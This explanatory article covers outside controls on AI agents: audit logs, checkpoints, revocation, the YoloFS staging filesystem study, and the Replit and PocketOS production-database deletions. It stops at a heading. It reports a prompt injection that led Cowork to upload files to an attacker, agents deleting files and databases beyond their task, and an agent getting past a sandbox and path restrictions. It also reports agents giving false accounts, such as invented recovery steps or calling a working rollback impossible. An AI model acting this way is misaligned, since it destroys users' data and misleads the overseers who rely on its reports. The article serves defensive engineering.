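# Reviewing, restoring and revoking AI agent work from outside the sandbox

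## Controlling an AI agent from outside its sandbox

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools such as a command shell, a database, an email account or a web service. It can delete a file or send a message by mistake, whereas a chatbot's mistake stays on the screen until a person acts on it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, reports that agents are already used in critical infrastructure and defence and are built to run without continuous human intervention.

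An agent's operators, the people who run it, can try to make the model behave well through training and instructions. They can also set up controls that work no matter how the model behaves: a record of what it did, a saved copy of the systems it changes, and a switch that cuts off its access. An outside control is one that the operator can use and the agent cannot alter.

### The parts of an agent

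*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats an agent as a model plus a control loop, an interface, stored state and a set of permissions. A model's capability does not determine its authority to act, so even a weak model may have broad access.

The harness is the program around the model. The model produces text that names a tool and its arguments. The harness executes that call and adds the result to the model's input, and this loop repeats until the task ends. Because the model never accesses files directly, an operator can attach controls to the harness or to the service that receives the call.

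The agent's commands run in a restricted environment called a sandbox. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists typical restrictions: a partial view of the file system, bounded network access, and no credentials unless someone explicitly grants them. A credential is a key, token or session that proves to a service what its holder may do. A service that receives a valid credential will normally carry out the request, no matter who sent the request.

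For that reason, it matters where the credentials are stored. *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an early design that kept the harness, the credentials and the code Claude wrote in one container. An attacker who planted instructions in text the agent would read (a prompt injection) could get the access tokens just by persuading Claude to read its own environment. The later design keeps the tokens out of the sandbox's reach. For many tools, a separate proxy fetches the credential from a vault and makes the call, so the agent can use an account without seeing its credentials.

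### What a sandbox leaves open

A sandbox limits the harm an agent can do but cannot eliminate it, because the agent needs access to something real to do its task. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, is an example. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that Cowork runs the agent's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and file system. Of the user's files, the machine exposes only a workspace folder that the user selects and a settings folder. Anthropic acknowledges that a compromised Claude could still damage the workspace, and that connectors give it access to other services.

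Permission to delete files in that folder covers the only copy of a contract as well as an obsolete draft. Cowork has a mode that allows writing but forbids deletion, though an agent that can write to a file can presumably still destroy its contents by overwriting them.

Data can also leave an intact sandbox by a permitted route. In one case reported to Anthropic by an outside party, a malicious file in the workspace contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the traffic because Cowork needs to reach Anthropic's servers to function. Anthropic then added a proxy that passes only requests carrying the session's own token.

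Isolation also makes oversight harder, because corporate security software on the host computer cannot monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can collect event logs afterwards, but Anthropic says this is not the same as live monitoring.

### Three powers and a test for each

**Inspecting the history.** The operator reviews what the agent did by reading an audit record, a saved log of its actions. The agent must be unable to edit this record. To show what can go wrong, the Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical update agent with broad write access. Someone asks it to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The guidance recommends giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete them until a person approves it.

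Anthropic's hosted agents keep an append-only log outside the harness. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, the log covers every model call, tool call and result, so an operator can reconstruct a whole run from it. By contrast, *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) found no audit trail in 40% of the projects it examined. Another 20% kept structured records with times, users and operations, and only 5% had tamper-evident records, which use cryptography to expose later edits.

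A record can pass the test and still be uninformative. Anthropic points out that when a poisoned web page or document steers an agent into leaking data, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. To recognise the leak, the reviewer has to know what the agent was supposed to be doing.

**Restoring an earlier state.** The operator puts a system back exactly as it was before an action, usually from a saved state called a checkpoint. Restoration must not depend on the agent, so the copy has to be made whether or not the agent cooperates and stored where the agent cannot delete it. A person also has to be able to restore it with the agent switched off.

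Common products only partly meet this requirement. The file checkpoints in Anthropic's agent development kit save a copy of a file before the agent changes it through one of three named editing tools, but not before a shell command overwrites it. Microsoft's code editor guide, *Review and revert agent changes*, likewise tells users to look for changes made outside the tracked tools. Docker's agent records the state of the working directory in a hidden repository, separate from the project's own version history. This meets the requirement only if the agent's shell can't write to that repository, which depends on the installation. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) takes a stricter approach called staging, in which the file system holds the agent's changes apart from the real files until the user accepts them.

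**Revoking access.** Revoking access means withdrawing a credential or permission already granted. The service the agent acts on must enforce the withdrawal, because a stop button in the harness stops only the harness. If a service checked the agent's permissions only once, at start-up, it will keep accepting requests under a permission the operator has since withdrawn, which is why the Australian Signals Directorate recommends a check at every request.

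In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) explain that the usual signals that an agent has been stopped prove little. An acknowledged cancellation shows only that some endpoint accepted or attempted the request, a process exit shows only that one process ended, and a revoked token shows only that one token no longer works. None of these covers a message that another service has already queued. Their protocol therefore relies on a fence, a check at the receiving service that rejects requests made under withdrawn authority.

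It also helps if revoking an agent's access causes little disruption. Cowork's agent uses a token for a single session, and an operator can cancel that token without locking the user out.

### Approval before an action, correction after it

The three powers deal with actions the agent has already taken or is about to repeat. Approval comes earlier, when the agent proposes an action and waits for a person to allow it. It is the only manual control that can prevent the first harmful action.

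Approving each of an agent's actions takes sustained attention. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked permission before every file change, shell command and network connection, and Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of the prompts. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, but the company also reports that people paid less attention to each prompt as the prompts accumulated, a tendency known as approval fatigue. It then put a sandbox around the agent, which cut the number of prompts by 84%. Experienced users use automatic approval about twice as often as new ones, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works, so they have moved some of their supervision from approving actions to correcting them.

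Two papers propose different rules for which actions should still need human approval. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) divides permissions into reading, editing inside the sandbox, and full access, which covers network use, credentials, deployment and destructive file operations. It requires human approval for full access because the consequences can extend beyond the sandbox. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires explicit authorisation for any action that no later action could offset. The second rule seems the better guide to what reviewers should focus on, because a destructive edit to a well-backed-up folder can be reversed with some inconvenience, whereas even a harmless-looking email can be impossible to recall.

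An agent's work can be corrected by restoration or compensation. Restoration returns a system to its earlier state. Compensation is a second action that offsets the first without erasing it. A refund, for example, returns a customer's money but doesn't undo the week they spent without it. *Mnemosyne* (2026), a design for checking and repairing AI-generated workflows, uses both because returning to a checkpoint resets the saved state but doesn't reverse external effects such as a payment, a sent email or a disclosed secret. It deletes nothing, recording the compensation as a later transaction and keeping the original entry for audit. Neither restoration nor compensation is standard yet. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, calls rollback the rarest capability in that field.

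### How much happens before a stop

An operator who relies on correction accepts that some actions will happen first. A simple formula gives their number:

actions taken before a stop = action rate × (time to notice + time to decide + time for the stop to take effect)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent takes 20 actions a minute. Its operator needs 30 minutes to notice a problem and 10 minutes to decide what to do, and the stop needs 5 minutes to take effect. The agent takes 900 actions (20 × 45) during those 45 minutes.

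Of the 900 actions, 600 happen before anyone notices the problem, 200 while someone decides what to do, and 100 while the agent is being stopped. An instantaneous kill switch would still leave 800. Halving the time to notice would save 300. Limiting the agent to 5 actions a minute would reduce the total to 225 without anyone reacting faster, but the agent would work more slowly. The formula assumes a steady rate and counts actions rather than damage, and one email can do more damage than several hundred file edits.

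In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) calculates the effect of the last of the three delays for credentials that expire after a set time. If a credential stays valid for 60 seconds after it is revoked, a person making one request a second can make 60 unauthorised requests, while an agent making 100 a second can make 6,000. Parakhin, an engineer at the identity-management company Okta, proposes credentials that expire after a fixed number of operations instead. The agent must then request a new credential, and a revoked agent is refused one, so the cap limits the unauthorised operations per credential however fast the agent works. In Parakhin's simulation, a cap of 50 allowed 50 unauthorised operations, compared with 6,000 under timed expiry. The simulation uses the paper's own model, so it confirms the arithmetic more than it tests any real service.

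In the invented example, a cap of 50 would lower the last term from 100 actions to at most 50, and the total to at most 850. The agent takes the first 800 actions while its authority is still valid, because nobody has yet decided to withdraw it.

### One agent with a folder, a database and an email account

In another invented case with the same delays, a wholesaler uses an agent to tidy its customer records. The agent can write to a shared folder, update a customer database and send email. At 2:00 it misreads a column and starts treating active customers as closed accounts. An employee notices at 2:30, the manager decides to stop the agent at 2:40, and the stop takes effect at 2:45. By then the agent has taken 900 actions.

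| What the agent did | Inspect | Restore | Revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted 600 files in the shared folder | Yes, if the file server keeps its own log | Yes, from a copy the agent could not delete | Prevents further deletions |
| Changed 290 database records | Yes, from the database's own log | Yes, but a full restore also discards colleagues' entries since 2:00 | Prevents further changes |
| Sent 10 emails telling customers that their accounts were closed | Yes, from the mail server's log | No; a correction can only compensate | Prevents further emails, except perhaps those already in a queue |

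Revocation comes first, because an agent that still holds a working credential can delete the files again after the manager restores the folder. Inspection comes next, because the manager needs to know when the error began to choose the right copy to restore. Staff can also use the log to reverse the 290 wrong changes in the database one by one, which keeps the orders that colleagues entered in the meantime. This is harder if someone has since edited the same records.

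Restoring a backup can't unsend the emails. If one of them also contained the password to a supplier's website, the wholesaler couldn't undo the disclosure but could revoke the password by changing it. Requiring approval for the emails alone would have taken ten prompts. Requiring it for every other action too would have added 890, and the manager would probably have stopped reading the prompts well before the last email came up.

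## A filesystem that holds an agent's changes until a person accepts them

In the wholesaler example, the manager could restore the shared folder only because someone had kept a copy that the agent couldn't delete. A filesystem can make that copy unnecessary by keeping the agent away from the real files. The filesystem is the part of an operating system that carries out every request to read or change a file. YoloFS, a research filesystem for Linux, stores an agent's changes in a separate place and shows the agent the disk as if those changes had already been made. It applies them to the real disk only when the user accepts them.

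Researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, Microsoft Research and Iowa State University describe the system in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a paper for the 2026 Symposium on Operating Systems Principles (SOSP). The title refers to "YOLO mode" ("you only live once"), programmers' slang for letting an agent run without asking permission.

### 290 public reports of file damage

To learn what goes wrong without such a system, the researchers first collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. They left out duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action. GitHub bug reports made up 205 of the 290, and the others came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the US National Vulnerability Database (11). Claude Code accounts for 97 reports and OpenAI's Codex for 61. The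 rest concern Cursor, Gemini, Copilot and eight other products.

They counted 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks, and 83 weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause harm. They first labelled 100 reports by hand and settled their definitions. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its output and refined the definitions. They don't say how often the agent's labels matched their own.

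Across the 207 incidents and attacks, agents wrongly overwrote or altered files in 44% of cases, deleted files in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project folder. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's home directory instead, because the command shell reads "~" as that directory. Another, in Cowork, copied empty placeholders for legal documents stored in Apple's cloud. It then deleted the originals, and the user lost 110 documents.

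Among reports that show whether the user could get the data back, recovery was easy in 31% of cases, for example by fetching the last saved version from a code repository. It took substantial effort, such as searching through backups, in 29%. In the remaining 40%, all (23%) or part (17%) of the data was unrecoverable. The April 2026 preprint of *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the same percentages and bases them on 180 reports, so the 40% is about 72 cases. The outcome is unknown in the other 27 of the 207 reports. The share of all 207 with unrecoverable data could therefore range from about 35%, if none of the 27 involved permanent data loss, to about 48%, if all did.

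In 68% of the reports that show how the agent reacted to the damage it caused, it carried on as if nothing had happened. In 21% it acknowledged the damage and apologised, and in 11% it made false claims, such as invented test results or recovery steps that didn't exist. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. An operator who asks the agent what it did may get a wrong answer, even when no attacker is involved.

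All these percentages come from public complaints, a skewed sample of what agents do. Someone who loses a year's work is more likely to post about it than someone who restores a file in ten seconds, so the 40% probably overstates how often damage is permanent. The study also found 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, but users who never notice harm can't report it. Security researchers reported the 8% of cases in which the victim stayed unaware. No one knows how many sessions went well, so the reports can't give a rate of damage or show which product is safest.

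The reports are better evidence of how the damage happens. Harness failures contributed to 218 of the 290 reports, model errors to 168 and users' handling of approval requests to 105, with many reports in more than one group. In 77 reports, a rule covered the harness's own file tools but not the shell, so an agent that couldn't read a file with the built-in tool printed it with a shell command. Filters on shell commands failed in 52 reports, because they check the text of a command and many different commands have the same effect. For instance, a filter that blocks the standard delete command doesn't stop a line of Python that deletes the same file. All these routes end in a request to the filesystem, so the researchers put their controls there.

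### Git history within the agent's reach

Programmers already use Git, which saves the state of a project whenever someone makes a commit and can restore any committed version. By default, Git keeps this history in a folder called .git inside the project folder, so an agent with permission to edit the project can usually delete or overwrite the history too.

Several of the 290 reports describe this. Claude Code, running with its sandbox disabled, ran a recursive delete at the top of a repository instead of in a build subfolder. The command destroyed the .git folder and at least 76 commits that the user hadn't yet copied to another machine. In another case, Google's Gemini agent deleted a backup of a .git folder while tidying up. The commits could be recovered only from a snapshot made by ZFS, a filesystem that keeps earlier versions of its contents below the level at which the agent was working.

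Even with an intact history, Git can't restore work that nobody has committed, and some of its own commands discard such work. In one reported case, an agent deleted 11.5 hours of uncommitted design work by running two of these commands, `git reset --hard` and `git clean`. Git also skips files that the user has told it to ignore, which commonly include password files and large data files. It doesn't track anything outside the repository, such as system settings and personal documents.

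Copying commits to a remote server protects them from a local deletion, but not from an agent that holds a credential for the server. One report describes an agent that rewrote another contributor's history on the server with a force push. Snapshots from ZFS or the similar Btrfs are harder for an agent to damage, but they require a disk formatted with one of those filesystems. They also combine the agent's changes with everyone else's, so restoring one may discard a colleague's work. The checkpoints in several commercial products miss changes made through the shell.

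### How staging works

YoloFS sits on top of the existing filesystem. A command-line program runs each of the agent's commands in an environment where the command can access files only through YoloFS. Deletions therefore go through YoloFS whether they come from the shell, Python or a nested build script.

The system stores the contents of changed files separately from their names. A file store holds every file that the agent has created or altered, each under a number. A map in memory, called the override tree, records where each changed path now leads, which can be a numbered file in the store, a location on the real disk, or nothing. Whenever the map changes, the system adds a record to an append-only journal. The record's type is S for a path that now leads to a staged file, D for a deletion, or R for a rename.

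When the agent opens an existing file for editing, YoloFS first copies it into the store, and the agent edits the copy. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS marks the path as leading to nothing and leaves the real file alone. A rename only changes the map, so it takes the same time regardless of file size. OverlayFS, the layering filesystem that comes with Linux, copies the whole file when renaming it.

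The agent sees the real disk with its own changes applied. YoloFS looks up each path in the map and falls back on the real disk if the map has no entry. If the agent deletes a file, its next command won't find it, and if it edits code, its tests run on the edited version. The agent needs this to build each step on the previous one.

At the end of the session, the command-line program replays the journal to rebuild the map and compares each changed path with the real disk. It then shows the user a list of files added, modified, deleted or renamed. In one example, involving a malicious script, the list shows a new key in the file that controls who may log in to the computer, a deleted audit log, and the script itself renamed so that it would run whenever the user opens a shell. None of these changes has reached the real disk.

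The user can now commit the changes, abort the session or leave everything staged for later. YoloFS borrows the word "commit" from Git but uses it to mean applying the changes to the real disk. Aborting empties the map, the store and the journal. YoloFS qualifies as an outside control because the agent can neither commit nor abort. The kernel, the core of the operating system, checks which disk is visible to the calling process and refuses such requests from any process on the agent's side.

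An abort also clears the journal, so an operator who wants a record of a rejected session should save one before aborting. People will probably most want to investigate the sessions they reject.

The preprint version kept the journal and the file store in a folder called .yolo inside the project folder. Git also keeps its history there, where an agent can corrupt it, but the agent's commands reach .yolo only through YoloFS. According to *Design and implementation*, a page on the project's website, YoloFS treats Git's commands as ordinary file operations, so a user can recover a Git history that the agent has corrupted. The same mechanism should protect .yolo. A delete command that the user runs outside YoloFS would still destroy .yolo or Git's folder.

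### Six operations, step by step

In the paper's example, the real disk has a folder `a` with three files, `x`, `y` and `z`, and the agent performs six operations.

| Operation | Journal record | What the agent sees afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Empty `a/x` in order to rewrite it | S: `a/x` leads to staged file 1 | `a` with an empty `x`, `y` and `z` |
| 2. Write new text into `a/x` | None | `a` with the new `x`, `y` and `z` |
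| 3. Delete `a/y` | D: `a/y` leads to nothing | `a` with the new `x` and `z` |
| 4. Rename `a/x` to `a/y` | R: `a/y` leads to staged file 1, `a/x` to nothing | `a` with the new text under the name `y`, and `z` |
| 5. Create a folder `c` | S: `c` leads to staged item 2, an empty folder | `a` as before, and an empty `c` |
| 6. Move `a` into `c` under the name `b` | R: `c/b` leads to the real folder `a`, and `a` to nothing | `c/b` with the new `y`, and `z` |

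The second operation leaves no record because `a/x` already maps to staged file 1, so the agent writes directly to that file and the map doesn't change. The journal records where paths led, but not every write. A reviewer can see the file's final contents but can't tell how many times the agent rewrote it before then.

Replaying the five records gives the final map, in which the folder `c/b` maps to the real folder `a`. Within it, `y` maps to staged file 1 and `x` maps to nothing, while `z` has no entry and is read from the real disk. The user's review shows that the agent renamed `a` to `c/b`, modified `y` and deleted `x`. The review is accurate, but it omits that the new `y` started as a rewritten `x`, which appears only in the journal.

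If the user aborts, nothing needs restoring, because the agent never changed `a` or its three original files on disk. If the user commits, YoloFS creates `c`, moves the real folder into it, puts the new `y` in place and removes `x`. After that, only a separate backup could bring back the old text of `x` and `y`. Staging protects data only until the user accepts the changes, so a careless acceptance can be as destructive as an agent with direct access.

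### Going back without losing the record

With staging alone, a user would have to accept a bad command's changes or discard the whole session. YoloFS therefore takes a snapshot after each command by default. Each snapshot adds a marker to the journal and raises a counter. If the agent later edits a file that it staged before the latest marker, YoloFS makes a new copy and keeps the old one.

Each journal record also includes what its path pointed to before the change, so the command-line program can work out what a single command did from the records between two markers, without replaying the session from the start. The program shows the agent a summary of these changes after every command. For example, an agent that runs a "format code" command and sees two deleted documents in the summary has a reason to stop.

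To undo the command, the agent returns to an earlier snapshot, an operation called travel. The program replays the records that lead up to that snapshot and passes the resulting map to the kernel. It keeps the later records, adds a travel marker to the journal, and starts a new stretch of history after the marker.

Suppose the agent edits some files, takes a snapshot, runs a clean-up command and then decides the clean-up was a mistake. It travels back to the snapshot and does other work, but later finds that the clean-up was right after all. It can travel to the state just before its first return, and YoloFS then replays the edits and the clean-up but skips the work the agent did after that return. The skipped work is no longer part of the current state, but it stays in the journal, and the agent or the user can still inspect it or return to it.

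ZFS, by contrast, discards everything after the snapshot when it rolls back, so an agent could hide damage by rolling back. YoloFS keeps the abandoned steps in its journal, where the user can see them at the final review. The journal also helps in more ordinary cases, such as when a user wants to know why a task took so long and finds that the agent tried three bad approaches before a good one.

Keeping this history slows YoloFS little. In the researchers' tests, creating and reading files took no longer as snapshots accumulated, whereas OverlayFS couldn't handle more than about 50 snapshots. The researchers also replayed a real series of changes to the Linux kernel, including the builds. YoloFS was as fast as the ordinary Linux filesystem, except that it took an extra 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files.

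### Secrets need a decision beforehand

Staging can reverse a deletion because the original still exists, but it can't undo a leak. When an agent reads a password, nothing on the disk changes, so there is nothing to restore. Once the text is in the model's input, it has usually gone to the model provider's servers, and the agent's next command can send it elsewhere. Leaks made up 17% of the 207 cases, or about 35.

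YoloFS therefore checks permission before it lets a command open a file. The user can set one of five policies for a file or folder: allow everything, allow reading only, allow reading but ask before a write, ask every time, or deny everything. The most specific policy applies, so a user can allow access to a whole project but deny access to one file in it. When a policy requires YoloFS to ask, it pauses the command and shows the user the path, the operation and the program's name. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS refuses the request.

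In the paper's example, an agent builds a program with `cargo build`, a standard Rust command. The build script of a malicious dependency tries to read the user's private login key. A harness that requires approval for commands would show the user `cargo build`, which looks harmless. YoloFS instead prompts the user about access to the key. After the user refuses, the agent sees the blocked request next to the command's staged changes, goes back to the previous snapshot and tries a different dependency. The journal keeps the request and the refusal for the final review.

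This protection depends on where secrets are stored. By default, YoloFS asks the user before an agent accesses their home directory, but in the researchers' tests agents could work inside the project folder without needing permission. Many developers keep passwords in a .env file in that folder, so they would have to add a rule for it themselves.

A rule also applies to a path no matter which program opens it, so an agent can't get around it by using a different program, as it can with a command filter. But if a user permanently allows access to a key because a legitimate tool needs it, every script the agent runs later can access the key too. A one-time answer avoids this problem but leads to more prompts.

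### Eleven commands with hidden damage

The researchers ran two experiments. In the first, they wrote 11 small projects, each with a routine command that secretly did harm. For example, a clean-up script also deleted the project's documentation, a data migration emptied the data files, and a tool for checking code deleted source files. In three projects, the harmful lines were in a single script that the agent could read. In three others, they were in a script called by a build file, and in two, they were behind a chain of at least three steps. The last three projects used compiled programs without source code. The researchers did not tell the agents to look for damage.

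The main comparison used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, once with YoloFS and once without. Without YoloFS, the agent caused the damage in 10 of the 11 tasks. In the remaining task, it decompiled the program, saw what the program would do and asked the user first.

With YoloFS, the agent noticed the damage and undid it in eight tasks. After running a packaging command, it saw that the source folder, documentation and licence had disappeared, rolled back immediately, and then traced the cause through three levels of scripts. When the code checker deleted two files, the agent reasoned that "this seems unusual for a linting tool" and rolled back. The model was the same in both conditions, so the list of changed files and the ability to undo changes probably explain most of the improvement.

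In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. A deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, which the agent noticed but considered normal. An installation script overwrote the project's settings and its .env file with default values. A repair tool reset two configuration files, and the agent thought this was the intended repair. All three changes were plausible parts of the job, and only someone who knew what the user wanted could have recognised them as damage. YoloFS kept them staged, so the user could still have rejected them.

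The other agents ran without YoloFS. Copilot, with the same Claude model, caused the damage in ten tasks and asked the user in one. Gemini's agent caused it in nine and failed to run the command in two. In all 11 tasks, the command failed in Codex's sandbox, so Codex asked the user for permission to run it outside.

YoloFS's *Benchmark methodology and results*, another page on the project's website, credits the system with catching the damage in 11 of 11 tasks and Codex with catching it in none. This comparison is too generous to YoloFS. In three of the tasks nobody caught the damage, and the outcome depended on a user's decision, as it did with Codex, but the experiment included no user. A YoloFS user would have had a better basis for that decision, a list of deleted files instead of the text of a command, but the experiment doesn't show that the user would have decided correctly. The SOSP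 paper handles this better by listing the three tasks separately as correctable by the user and marking the results for Codex as "asked user".

The test projects were also tiny, with 10 to 41 lines of code. The researchers kept them small so the agents could inspect the code more easily, which gave the agents without YoloFS a fair chance. But a small project also has a short list of changes, so a missing source folder is hard to overlook. The Linux kernel workload ended with more than 100,000 files to commit. YoloFS can process such a list in seconds, but a person or a model is unlikely to check it as carefully as a short one.

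All 11 tasks contained damage, so they can't show how often an agent would undo a legitimate change by mistake. The paper also reports only one outcome per task, although a model may react differently on a second attempt. Agents corrected themselves in eight of the 11 tasks, which is good evidence that they can do so with this kind of help but weak evidence of how often they will.

None of the tasks involved an agent that tried to get around YoloFS. One of the 290 reports describes Claude Code getting past a list of forbidden paths, a sandbox and a restriction in the Linux kernel to finish its task. YoloFS should be harder to evade than a filter on command text, but the two experiments don't test that.

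### 112 routine tasks

The second experiment measured how often a user would have to step in during ordinary work. The researchers created 112 tasks by combining 18 simple operations, such as reading, copying, moving or deleting a file, with five to seven kinds of location inside and outside the project folder. They told all agents to use shell commands. A script answered the permission prompts, choosing "allow" and "don't ask again" wherever it could.

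| Agent | Tasks completed | User interactions per task | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 | 2.9 |

Over all 112 tasks, this comes to about 45 interactions for Claude Code with YoloFS and about 101 without. Most of the reduction is inside the project folder, where the average falls from 0.8 to zero because YoloFS can let the agent proceed and undo its changes later. For ordinary paths outside the project, the average falls only from 1.1 to 0.9. Codex also needs no approval inside the project, because it lets commands write there freely, with no staged copy in case one goes wrong.

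The count leaves out the final review. The researchers define an interaction as a point where the agent can't continue until the user acts, and for YoloFS they counted the permission requests. If a user reviewed the changes after every task, the total would be 1.4 interactions per task, compared with 0.9 for plain Claude Code. In practice, one review covers a whole session. If that review counts as one interaction and the averages hold over a session, YoloFS would need fewer interactions than Claude Code from the third task onwards (0.4 × 3 + 1 = 2.2, against 0.9 × 3 = 2.7). However, reading a long list of changes takes far more effort than answering one prompt, and the experiment didn't measure the effort of either.

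No human reviewer took part in either experiment. A script that always answers "allow" is a reasonable way to count prompts, but it can't show whether people answer them well. The researchers' case for YoloFS depends on people making better decisions when they see a few requests about specific files and then one list of actual changes. That seems plausible, because their study found 31 reports in which the prompt didn't tell the user enough and 80 in which the user had switched prompts off or approved everything. But a user who is tired of prompts may also accept the final list without reading it. How carefully developers review agents' work is a question for separate studies.

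### Changes that never pass through the filesystem

YoloFS can stage only the changes that are written through it. In the tests, the researchers connected it to Claude Code with a hook that reroutes the agent's commands. According to the preprint, a user can also run the whole agent inside YoloFS. An operator who relies on the hook should check that it covers the harness's own editing tools as well as the shell, because an edit that bypasses YoloFS would change the real file directly.

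YoloFS doesn't hold back network traffic until the user commits. Suppose the agent runs a deployment script that uploads a website and then deletes the local source folder. The user can abort and keep the folder, but the new website is already online. Git commits that the agent has pushed to a remote server also stay there after an abort. When the agent sends a command to a database server running outside YoloFS, the server makes the change through its own access to the disk, even if both programs are on the same computer. The researchers limit their claims to files and treat databases, web services and cloud systems as a complementary problem. They suggest that the same approach could work there, by showing the effects, making them reversible where possible, and asking before any that can't be reversed.

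Staging can also create conflicts, because the real files may change before the user accepts the agent's versions. YoloFS gives several agents separate views of the same folder and leaves merging their work to other tools. If an agent edits a document on Monday and a colleague edits the real file on Tuesday, committing the agent's version could overwrite the colleague's edits. A user who leaves changes staged for days should compare them with the current files before accepting them.

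If the wholesaler's agent had reached the shared folder through YoloFS, YoloFS would have staged the 600 deletions, and the manager could have rejected them at 2:45 without looking for a backup. Colleagues would have kept using the files in the meantime. The 290 changes to the customer database and the 10 emails would still have gone through immediately.

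## Two deleted production databases and their recovery

YoloFS can't hold back a change when an agent deletes a database on another company's servers, so recovery depends on whether a copy survives and whether someone can reach it. In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, a service for building and hosting software, deleted the database behind a project by the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. In April 2026 an agent in the code editor Cursor deleted the database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental firms. Both were production databases, which hold a business's live data. Lemkin's team restored its data with Replit's rollback feature about a day later. PocketOS waited about two days for its hosting company to recover a recent copy.

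### A rollback the agent called impossible

Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, had spent nine days building an app by telling Replit's agent what he wanted, a practice known as vibe coding. According to Fortune (2025), the project was under a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any change to the live system. The freeze consisted only of instructions to the agent. SaaStr reports that these included eleven warnings in capital letters, and that Replit's design offered no way to enforce a freeze.

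On 18 July Lemkin posted on X that the agent had deleted the database the day before. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces his posts and the agent's replies. The agent told him it had run `npm run db:push` without asking, and that this had destroyed the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. SaaStr repeats both figures. A command with that name usually changes a database's structure to match the program's code, and it can remove tables. The agent's own explanation is the source for which command it ran, and that explanation was wrong on other points.

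The project used a single database for development and live data, so the agent could delete customers' records with the access it had for testing its code, without searching for another credential. SaaStr takes some of the blame, because it had never occurred to the team that the database was shared.

When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that Replit's rollback didn't cover databases and that it had destroyed every version of this one. Both statements were false. His team ran the rollback anyway, and it worked. The Stack (2025) quotes a Replit quick-start guide that supports his report. According to the guide, a rollback discards everything after a checkpoint, including "any database changes". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, also wrote that the company had backups and a one-click restore for the whole project.

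Masad says the agent gave the false answer because it couldn't consult Replit's internal documentation. SaaStr describes the answer as an attempt to conceal the deletion. Missing documentation could explain the mistake about the rollback feature, but it is a weaker explanation for the agent's claim that it had destroyed every version, because that claim was about its own actions. A language model can also make such a false statement without intending to deceive, and the published messages don't show whether the agent intended to. Either way, Lemkin would have lost the data if he had believed the agent. Some of the agents in the 290 reports collected for YoloFS similarly invented recovery steps.

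The rollback probably reached the live records because they were in the development database, the same flaw that had exposed them. Replit's guide described it as a rollback of the development environment. SaaStr reports a successful recovery and lists no missing records. But a rollback also discards code written after the checkpoint, and Lemkin's team had rewritten several core pages on the day of the deletion, so some of that work may have been lost.

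### One request to Railway

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published the first account of the second incident, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, on 25 April 2026, a day after it happened. Cursor's agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's test environment, a copy of the system where programmers try out changes. A credential there didn't match, and the agent tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the disk that PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, attaches to a service.

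The agent needed a Railway token to delete a volume, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token gave access to the whole Railway account. The agent used it to send a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs send Railway instructions. Railway immediately deleted the volume, which turned out to hold the production database. Crane says this took nine seconds.

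The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and it listed the rules it had broken. Many news reports treated this text as a confession. ServiceNow, which sells software for controlling agents, warns in its post *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* that an explanation generated afterwards may have no causal connection to what the agent did, and it advises operators to ask for session logs. The evidence for the token and the request is stronger, because Railway's account also describes them.

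PocketOS had given the agent written rules, including one against running destructive commands nobody had asked for. Like Lemkin's freeze, these rules worked only if the model followed them. A stop button wouldn't have helped either, because a single action caused the whole loss in nine seconds, less time than it took to notice.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens can be limited. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything, and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab lists tokens for an account, a workspace and a single project, and writes that customers can limit a project token to one environment. He concedes that the steps for creating a token made the broadest kind the easiest to get.

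If Abdelwahab's list is right, Crane was wrong that no narrower token existed. The agent's guess would have been correct if its token had been limited to the test environment. But these three kinds of token differ in which systems they cover, and Abdelwahab describes none limited to one kind of operation, such as managing domains. PocketOS needed the token for its live domains, so even a token limited to that one project might have been able to delete the production volume.

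### How much PocketOS got back

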